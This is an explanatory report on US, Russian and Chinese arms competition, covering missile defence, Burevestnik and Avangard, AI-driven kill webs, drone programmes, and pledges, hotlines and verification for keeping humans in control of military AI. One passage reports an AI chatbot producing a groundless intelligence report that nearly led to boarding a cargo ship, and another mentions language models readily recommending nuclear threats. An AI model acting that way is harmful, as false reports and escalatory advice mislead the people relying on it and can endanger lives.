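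Consistency does not prove that a reason is sincere, because a leader who wanted these weapons for other reasons would also use missile defence as an excuse. In the 1980s the Soviet Union grouped its responses to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an earlier American plan for a missile shield, into four programmes. One of them included a hypersonic glider called Albatross, an ancestor of Avangard, according to a Soviet official's notes. Podvig found in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that Soviet leaders were seriously worried about SDI, but most of the weapons in those programmes had existed before it. The Soviet arms industry had packaged them together to win support.

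The design of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, supports Moscow's account that Russia is reacting to American missile defences. The missile is harder to build than a ballistic missile, far slower, and dangerous to test, so a state facing no missile defences would have little use for it. Mulko (2026), in *Expert notes the role of the Burevestnik missile in strategic balance*, quotes the Russian military commentator Igor Korotchenko, who told the state broadcaster Vesti that Russia is testing something that flies low and is hard to detect because Golden Dome is meant mainly to intercept from orbit.

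Burevestnik flies low but slower than sound. ThePrint argues that its low speed makes it easier to intercept than many other missiles and gives defenders more time to try. Russia says the 14,000-kilometre flight lasted about 15 hours, an average of some 930 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a missile launched from Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia tests it, would need more than seven hours to reach Washington by the shortest route. It could not destroy American missiles in their silos before the president had time to decide whether to launch them, so it adds very little pressure to launch on warning. It makes more sense as a retaliatory weapon, as does Poseidon, which is even slower. Avangard is the exception because it travels about as fast as a ballistic warhead and conceals its target for longer.

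Russia may not need any of these weapons to get past current American defences. By Pimpale's figures, American interceptors would stop about 24 warheads on average, or 1.5% of the roughly 1,600 that Russia has ready on ballistic missiles. If an American first strike left only 80 of those warheads (5%), the interceptors would stop 30% of them, but 56 would still get through. An article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, concedes that Russia's existing missiles can destroy any adversary "both today and tomorrow". It presents Burevestnik and Poseidon as insurance against defences of the "day after tomorrow".

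Russia has deployed few Avangards as insurance against missile defences. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 12 among the 1,092 warheads it assigns to Russia's land-based missiles, or about 1%, seven years after the first entered service. If Russia expected missile defences to stop its ordinary warheads, it would presumably have built more Avangards.

Of the three pairs, the United States and Russia show the clearest reaction. Russia's weapons came after the American decision, their design is consistent with a response to it, and at least Burevestnik would probably not exist without missile defences to evade. But Russia is responding mainly to what American defences might become, and so far with small numbers of weapons. The exchange has continued. After the October 2025 tests, Trump declared that the United States needed to resume nuclear testing, though by January he had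 not explained what he meant.

### Kill webs and cheap drones

The dispute over missile defence is much older than AI's role in it. AI matters much more in the competition between the United States and China over kill webs, where software has to sort more data than people could.

On the weekend of 5 December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said that China had created "literally their own version of a Joint Fires Network". The American Joint Fires Network, which had been in development for a long time, shares targets among forces across the Pacific. Rounds said that China had been adding AI to its version over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). He has access to secret intelligence, but he gave no details that outsiders could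 check.

Public information about China's network suggests that its designers had American forces in mind. An aircraft carrier travelling at 55 kilometres an hour moves about 14 kilometres during a 15-minute missile flight, so a missile fired from far away needs updates on the ship's position during the flight. In January 2024 a satellite photographed a full-scale target shaped like an American carrier on a range in the Xinjiang desert. China's interest in targeting carriers plausibly began in 1996, when the United States sent two of them to waters near Taiwan during a crisis. China deployed its first ballistic missile designed to hit ships in the years that followed.

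According to Saalman, Chinese researchers writing in technical journals examine American progress in military AI, including drone swarms, generative AI, robots and systems that combine people with machines, while China pursues similar capabilities. They also warn that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University was more hopeful, arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information where rivals distrust each other, and that a country worried about AI could protect its silos better. These writings are good evidence that Chinese experts follow American work closely, but weaker evidence about China's decisions, because academics do not choose its weapons.

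The United States, for its part, has started one drone programme after another.

| Date | Step | Main purpose, according to officials |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years | Offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles |
| September 2024 | Replicator 2 | Defend against small drones |
| July 2026 | A single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems | Bring scattered programmes together |
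| September 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command | Apply the lessons of Ukraine |
| October 2026 | A request for $50 billion | Produce drones in very large numbers |

China was the explicit reason for Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) still described competition with China as one of the main things at stake when the Biden administration left office. By then the Pentagon had already turned the second round of buying towards defence against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*).

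The reasons have since shifted. When Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have some of the powers of a separate armed service and should open in October 2027, if Congress passes the necessary legislation.

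China and the United States are probably reacting to each other here, but not equally. China built much of its network to find and hit American ships, and the United States began Replicator partly to cope with the size of China's forces. Without China, the Pentagon would still want cheap drones because of what it has learned from Ukraine and Iran. China would want modern networks even if the United States were not a rival, but it would have much less need to track carriers thousands of kilometres from its coast.

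If one country let its network fire without human approval because it feared the other was about to do so, that reaction would affect decision time more directly. No official has described such a decision, though a country could easily hide a change in software. Rounds came closest to describing one, warning that the use of AI in these networks was bringing the two countries near a point "where war could happen a lot more quickly".

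### Who wants these weapons, and why

A rival's weapons are only one reason for a government to build more of its own. Governments also act on poor information, learn from other countries' wars and listen to companies that want to sell to them.

Secrecy has led to both overestimates and underestimates. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its nuclear forces, slightly more than a year earlier. The large increase in shorter-range nuclear weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened. Rounds and Meink, by contrast, both said that they had expected China to progress, but not so quickly. Wohlstetter's figures from the 1960s likewise show that bad estimates are common but do not always exaggerate the threat. The end of New START in February 2026 makes future estimates harder, because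 planners can no longer treat a treaty ceiling as the most that the other side is likely to deploy. The Insider's *Missing the mark* observes that the treaty's end left the American and Russian arsenals without any agreed limits for the first time since the 1970s.

Recent wars explain much of the American interest in drones. Iran destroyed dozens of MQ-9 Reapers, large American drones, during the 2026 war. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force now wants a cheaper successor in large numbers, and much sooner than it had planned. This change did not require any new Chinese or Russian weapons, but a lesson from one war can still intensify a rivalry elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, so American planners have reason to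 expect that what worked for Iran will reach China.

Companies have an obvious interest, and some now help to define what the military needs. Project Meridian, which Hegseth announced along with the new command, will identify the technologies that American forces must master. Its three directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Smaller firms benefit from Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition. Experts quoted in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) see it as part of a wider effort to cultivate defence start-ups. When Reuters revealed Shiyan-33's role, the chief executive of Vantor, which sells satellite images and had photographed the satellite, said, "China is moving fast in space, and we need to move faster."

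None of this proves that companies caused the programmes, since companies also seek out work that the government is offering to fund. AI companies also differ over military uses of their technology. Anthropic lost its military business because it would not drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Industry probably has more influence over which weapons a government buys than over whether that government sees another country as a rival.

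The armed services also compete for money, and officials who need it from Congress have good reason to stress what China is doing. At the forum where he confirmed the Chinese test, Paparo was asked how he would use an extra $10 billion against China, and said he would spend all of it on space. Hegseth wants $50 billion for drones and hopes to get it through a special budget bill (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

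But Congress can also slow an arms race. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $43 billion for missile defence in the regular budget, on top of $24 billion that Congress had already provided separately, for a total of $67 billion. For 2027, Trump asked for $68 billion in the regular budget and another $18 billion for Golden Dome, for a total of $86 billion. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that the extra $18 billion was unlikely to come through, and without it the total would hardly grow. Sarah Elfreth, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that Golden Dome was a higher priority for the administration than for the committee's members.

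Prestige matters most in Russia. Putin has called Burevestnik a unique weapon that no other country possesses. *Expensive, Dangerous and Useless*, from the Bulgarian outlet Mediapool, reports that American scientists consider it all three. A February 2026 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment found that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95% to 92% in 2025, and that Putin seemed far more interested in new kinds of missile. A leader who cared only about getting warheads past American defences might have spent the money replacing old missiles and adding decoys.

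Fear of falling behind may be the most important driver in space, and it is easy to mistake for a reaction to a particular weapon. Meink said that the United States had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that Chinese testing had made it "irresponsible" to keep holding back. A Chinese official could say the same about American research on orbital interceptors, which goes back to the 1980s. If each government works on a technology because it suspects that the other will master it first, their programmes will look alike and may appear at about the same time, even though neither began as a response to the other. That would explain Golden Dome and Shiyan-33 better than the idea that one simply prompted the other.

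### Race or ordinary modernisation?

Weapons wear out, so a government may replace old missiles with better ones without racing anyone. Kristensen and colleagues describe Russia as being in the late stages of a decades-long programme to replace all of its Soviet-era nuclear weapons. The programme has been delayed repeatedly, which would be odd if Russia believed it was in a desperate race. The United States is also replacing its Cold War missiles and submarines. Journalists can too easily treat any purchase as a move against a rival. Fulco's *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates* presents a $694 million American contract for a new air-launched missile as the latest sign of a three-way arms race, but routine modernisation also involves contracts of that size.

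Comparing a new weapon with the one it replaces helps to distinguish modernisation from a response to a rival. Russia's oldest heavy missile, which entered service in 1988, carries ten warheads. Its delayed successor, Sarmat, is also expected to carry ten. The air-launched Kinzhal appears to be an existing ground-launched missile adapted for aircraft. Sarmat and Kinzhal are both better explained as modernisation than as a response to any recent US action, even though Russian officials advertise the missiles' ability to defeat missile defences.

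Burevestnik, Poseidon, America's planned orbital interceptors and most of China's 320 new silos do not replace older systems, so the need to retire old equipment cannot explain them. China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. Even if that is sincere, the minimum depends on how many missiles China expects to survive an American attack and get past American defences. If the United States improves either its weapons or its defences, China's minimum rises, and a government that believes it is only meeting its own needs will still build more because of what its rival has done.

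## Which agreements and safeguards could slow the cycle

Rival governments can agree to limit their weapons, and each can make its own forces less likely to act on a mistake. These measures affect different parts of the cycle, so one may succeed without changing the other parts. For instance, a ban on letting software launch nuclear missiles would not make those missiles any safer from a first strike, even if every country obeyed it.

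| Part of the cycle | Measures | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to decide | War plans that never depend on launch on warning; fewer weapons on alert | Leaders must trust that enough weapons would survive |
| False alarms | Independent sensors; launch notifications; hotlines | The message has to reach the crew that needs it |
| Threats to retaliatory forces | Limits on warheads, orbital interceptors and submarine patrols near a rival's coast | The side that is ahead has to give something up |
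| Incentive to match the rival | Shared rules on autonomous weapons; exchanges of data; inspections | Software is hard to inspect |

Recent diplomacy on military AI has mostly produced promises that people will stay in control. The promises sound alike but cover very different things.

### From "informing and executing" to "major" actions

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. This commitment covers the warning as well as the order, as does General Cotton's later promise to the Senate.

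In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This statement would still allow a president to decide alone, based on a warning written by software. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the declaration was not a formal agreement. A year later, China's arms-control white paper used broader language about human control of military AI.

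At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House said that the two sides had also agreed to use Trump's term. The difference in names is minor, but it shows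 that each government publishes its own version of what they agreed. The Chinese version also said that AI "must be kept under human control".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

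China has not confirmed this in its published accounts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence". Neither account mentions military decisions. Beijing may have left out something the leaders agreed on, or Bessent may have given Xi's general phrase a more specific meaning. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that a week after Bessent spoke, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

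| Date | What people are to control | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Every action critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions | The United States, for its own forces |
| November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| November 2025 | Military AI in general | China |
| September 2026 | AI in general | China, in its account of the summit |
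| November 2026 | "Major" military actions | The United States, in Bessent's account |

The only promise about weapons that both governments have clearly confirmed is still the one from 2024.

### What is a major military action?

Bessent's versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a decision to switch on a patrol boat's gun radar, but "major military actions" would not. He did not define "major", so a government could judge it by the type of weapon, the number of weapons or the likely consequences.

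A nuclear launch is major by any of these measures. An air-defence battery that fires 40 interceptors in a minute uses many weapons, but neither government is likely to accept a rule that lets incoming missiles through. A single interceptor in orbit is a small weapon, but it could start a war if it destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher by mistake. Probably no one would count two uncrewed boats sinking each other near a reef as major, although unintended clashes are most likely to begin with incidents of that size.

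The phrase about launching an operation also leaves a gap, because a human is still involved in the launch if a general orders an attack and software then picks every target.

China has defined unacceptable weapons narrowly before. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed five features of "unacceptable" weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its own abilities. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban on that category would require armies to give up almost nothing. It would still allow weapons that act too fast for anyone to use the off switch.

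### When a person approves the machine's mistake

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American special operations analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding team had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. Huxiu's *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, takes this account from CNN, which relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

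If the account is right, people were involved throughout. Somebody had ordered the aircraft into the air, so the operation would have met the standard Bessent described even if the boarding had gone ahead. The senior analyst prevented the boarding by going back to the evidence, and had time to do so because cargo ships move slowly.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. A reviewer with 15 minutes for each target and the original images might find eight of the errors. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each and only the software's summary might find one. The first would approve two wrong targets and the second nine, but in both cases an army could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike.

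The options presented to a leader also matter. A leader who picks one of three strikes drafted by software makes a real decision, but from a list that leaves out waiting. The language models that Jensen and colleagues tested readily recommended nuclear threats, so such a list could easily include one. A stricter rule would require every list to include an option to wait and at least one option that people drafted without the software.

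### Turning the principle into procedures

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". The ways control can fail suggest several possible safeguards.

The most obvious safeguard is a minimum decision time. No government can directly enforce one for nuclear weapons, because the time available depends on the flight time of the enemy's missiles. It can instead adopt a rule that no war plan may require the president to decide before the first warhead lands. Chambers and colleagues found that American planners already try not to depend on launch on warning, so a public rule would mostly formalise what they do. Russia would find such a rule harder to accept because it keeps more of its warheads on land.

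For conventional targeting, a minimum review time would cost little. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which 32 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Keeping up the same number of targets every day would require more analysts, but their pay would be tiny next to the cost of the missiles. A shortage of qualified analysts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Some targets also move away within 15 minutes, so the rule would need an exception for them, which commanders would be tempted to apply too broadly.

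For early warning, the safeguard is to keep at least one chain of detection free of the AI that interprets the others, so that a flaw in that software cannot corrupt them all. Requiring two chains to confirm an attack would cause few additional misses. If two independent chains each detect 99% of attacks, both will detect about 98%. The arrangement would cost more money, because the military would have to maintain two sets of software and train crews on both.

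An automatic stop would work like the pause that ended the selling in the flash crash. Navies could program an uncrewed boat to respond with no more force than was used against it, then hold fire until a person had reviewed the exchange. In the clash near the reef, A's boat might still have shot down B's drones, but B's shore battery would have waited. A ten-minute pause would do little harm when only an uncrewed boat is at risk but would be disastrous for an airbase with 40 missiles approaching, so designers would have to set different limits for different weapons.

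Audits can test whether reviewers check the software's proposed targets. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans to test whether screeners notice them, and an army could similarly plant wrong targets among the software's proposals. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted errors, their commander could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 100 errors of that kind. Early-warning crews should face planted alarms only in a separate simulator, because in 1979 a training scenario appeared on NORAD's displays as a real missile attack.

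The simplest rule is a ban on pre-delegating nuclear launch to a machine. It would not remove the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, but a government can address that fear in other ways, by naming human successors, moving some of them out of the capital and protecting the links to its submarines. Under the ban, governments could still pre-delegate launch to officers, who might have as little information as the machine.

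### Notices, hotlines and the new incident channel

A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. China and Russia signed their own agreement in 2009. The United States and China have none, though China gave Washington some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

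Launch notices lower the chance of a false alarm because a crew that expects a launch already has an innocent explanation for it. They would become more valuable if the United States put interceptors in orbit. With a day's warning of a Chinese satellite launch, operators could set the software not to fire at anything rising from that site at that hour. Operators might hesitate to do this in a crisis, when an attacker could use a notice as cover for a strike.

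Launch notices don't always reach the people who need them. Norway had told Russia about the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995, but the crews never got the message. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to receive and decode. Hotlines can also fail because one side doesn't answer. The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call.

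The September summit may improve on that record. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although its one-page statement gave few details.

The AI incident channel is even less defined. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two governments had not agreed who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and China did not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

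The channel's usefulness for preventing war would depend on that threshold. The cargo-ship incident involved an American user, a false report and no damage. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to volunteer it to Beijing, though both sides could learn from that sort of mistake. In the reef example, a call within ten minutes to explain that the boat had swerved to avoid a fishing vessel could have stopped both ministers from assuming the worst, but somebody would first have had to find that in the boat's records.

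Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Their title suggests that officials may need to know each other before an emergency. Brookings proposes a continuing exchange, rather than a negotiation, in which each side describes how it identifies and handles a specific risk and contacts the other if something urgent happens. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested beginning with how each country thinks AI could cause nuclear escalation. Such talks would suit the security dilemma because neither government would have to give up weapons to explain its fears.

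### Lower alert and the end of New START

A stronger measure is to take missiles off alert, for instance by storing warheads separately or disabling launchers in a way that takes hours to reverse. Those missiles could then not be launched in response to a false alarm that lasts only a few minutes. Silo missiles are the best candidates because they create nearly all the pressure to launch quickly.

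Critics object that both sides would rush to restore their missiles to readiness in a crisis. If one side needed six hours and the other 24, the first would have 18 hours in which only its missiles were ready. Restoring the missiles could also look like preparation for an attack, as dispersing mobile launchers can. The danger is smaller if the delays are equal and each side keeps enough submarines at sea to retaliate in the meantime. China, which has fewer missiles on submarines than the United States or Russia, would have the most reason to hesitate.

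Limits on the number of weapons address a different worry, that a rival could destroy most of a country's missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, and notices when weapons moved. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In a September 2025 speech, Putin complained about interceptors in space and offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

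The treaty did not limit software or alert levels, and its ceilings were high enough for either side to destroy the other. Its main value in slowing the cycle was the information it gave each side about the other's arsenal. Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could hold, so either country can now enlarge its deployed arsenal by adding warheads to existing missiles, and the other may not find out for some time.

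A replacement that included China looks distant. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation, but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China has long argued that the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, should cut first.

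### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. It works under a convention on conventional weapons, so its talks do not cover nuclear command or most decision aids. The group's draft text would have states ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in keeping with the laws of war, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate.

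Limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons can search for targets could help prevent unintended clashes. A drone allowed to search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes is much less likely to meet a rival's automated forces than one allowed to search a whole strait for a week.

The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Its mandate, which ran up to a review conference in November 2026, was only to produce "elements of an instrument" and left open whether the instrument would be binding, so even if all members had agreed, they would still have had to negotiate a treaty. No country can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 for further talks in December 2024. Russia was one of the three against. Willing states could write a treaty by themselves, as others did with landmines, but it would not bind the armies most involved in this rivalry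 unless they joined.

### What inspectors could check

Lonergan points out that the September measures are not arms control, because they include no means of enforcement or verification. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it.

Suppose a country has 400 launchers and has secretly altered 20 of them. Inspectors who examined 18 at random would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one altered launcher, and examining 45 would raise that to about 91%. Random inspection works when the alteration is an extra warhead, because nobody can easily remove one after inspectors choose a silo and before they arrive. But a technician could replace a line of software within minutes, so inspectors looking for altered software might find nothing however many launchers they examined.

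A country could use cryptography to give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its launch-control program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could later confirm that a launcher contained the same program without reading the code, which a rival could search for weaknesses. But the fingerprint would not show what the program does. Inspectors would also have to trust the device that computed it and make sure that no second computer was connected to the launcher.

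Physical parts are easier to check. Designers could build a launcher so that its firing circuit stays open until someone turns a key, and inspectors could put a seal on the circuit that breaks if anybody bypasses it. An intact seal would be evidence that a person has to act before the weapon fires, but inspectors could not tell from it how long that person would have to decide or what information they would be given.

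A battery's rate of fire can also provide evidence of whether people check its targets. If one person needs ten seconds to check a target, two operators can approve 12 in a minute. A rival that saw the battery engage 40 in a minute would know that the operators had not checked them all. A slow rate of fire would not prove that they always check, since the crew might have switched off the automatic mode for the occasion.

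| What a rival wants to know | How it could find out | How reliable the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Number of silos and large launchers | Satellite images | Good |
| Number of satellites in orbit | Radar and telescopes | Good, but their purpose may be unclear |
| Whether a person must act to fire | Sealed hardware and visits | Fair, if the owner cooperates |
| How long people had to decide | Protected records opened after an incident | Fair, but too late to prevent it |
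| How the software chooses targets | Reading and testing the code | Poor, because the code can change |

Negotiators could therefore limit the weapons and deployments that AI makes dangerous instead of the AI itself. For example, they could cap orbital interceptors, which the ABM Treaty banned altogether. Two thousand interceptors would be impossible to hide, but a small number would be difficult to verify. Outsiders tracked and photographed the satellite Shiyan-33 without establishing that it was armed. Keeping missile submarines away from a rival's coast would also lengthen warning times, whatever software either side used. However, this would be harder to check than a limit on silos because submarines are meant to be hard to find.

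Sealed records deserve more attention as a safeguard. Each navy could store its boats' sensor data and commands in a form it could not later alter, and agree to open the relevant part after a clash. A could then prove that its account of the fishing vessel was true. Navies would resist because the records could reveal the range of their sensors, so a joint commission might have to examine them in private.

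### Cheap promises and honest fools

Sceptics argue that governments give up nothing by promising to keep humans in control. No government is known to want software that starts nuclear wars, so a pledge not to build it may change nobody's plans. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by ABC News, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

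Even a promise that is easy to make can give officials something to cite when a contractor or a general proposes to remove a person from the process. This argument is much stronger for a detailed promise, because an officer can cite a rule that every target gets 15 minutes of review far more effectively than a general commitment to "human involvement". China was also warning about the dangers of military AI before the recent summits. Lonergan quotes a Chinese position paper from 2021 that lists strategic miscalculation and escalation among the risks.

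A more serious objection is that a side that keeps to the limits is at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. If the United States required a person to approve every interceptor and China secretly did not, American bases would be more exposed to attack. In the airbase example, most of the missiles got through when each interceptor needed approval. No commander would accept that risk in return for a promise that can't be verified, and it would be unreasonable to ask one to.

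Whether a safeguard can slow the cycle depends on how much a country that adopts it would lose if its rival cheated. Better sensors, a separate detection chain and a ban on machine-ordered nuclear launches protect a country from its own mistakes, so it should want them even if its rival has none. The experts in Schneider and Shugart's war game reached the same conclusion about safety rules for uncrewed vehicles. Bessent made a similar point about Shenzhen when he said that requiring a human for major operations had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of nuclear launches but much less true of a volley of missiles that must find moving ships, because the side that waits for human approval may lose.

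One power's restraint sometimes leads its rival to show restraint too, even without inspections. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would do the same with its bombers and 503 of its missiles. This is a limited counterexample to Harold Brown's complaint that the Soviets went on building when Americans cut, because Bush's missiles were due to be scrapped anyway and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's announcement.
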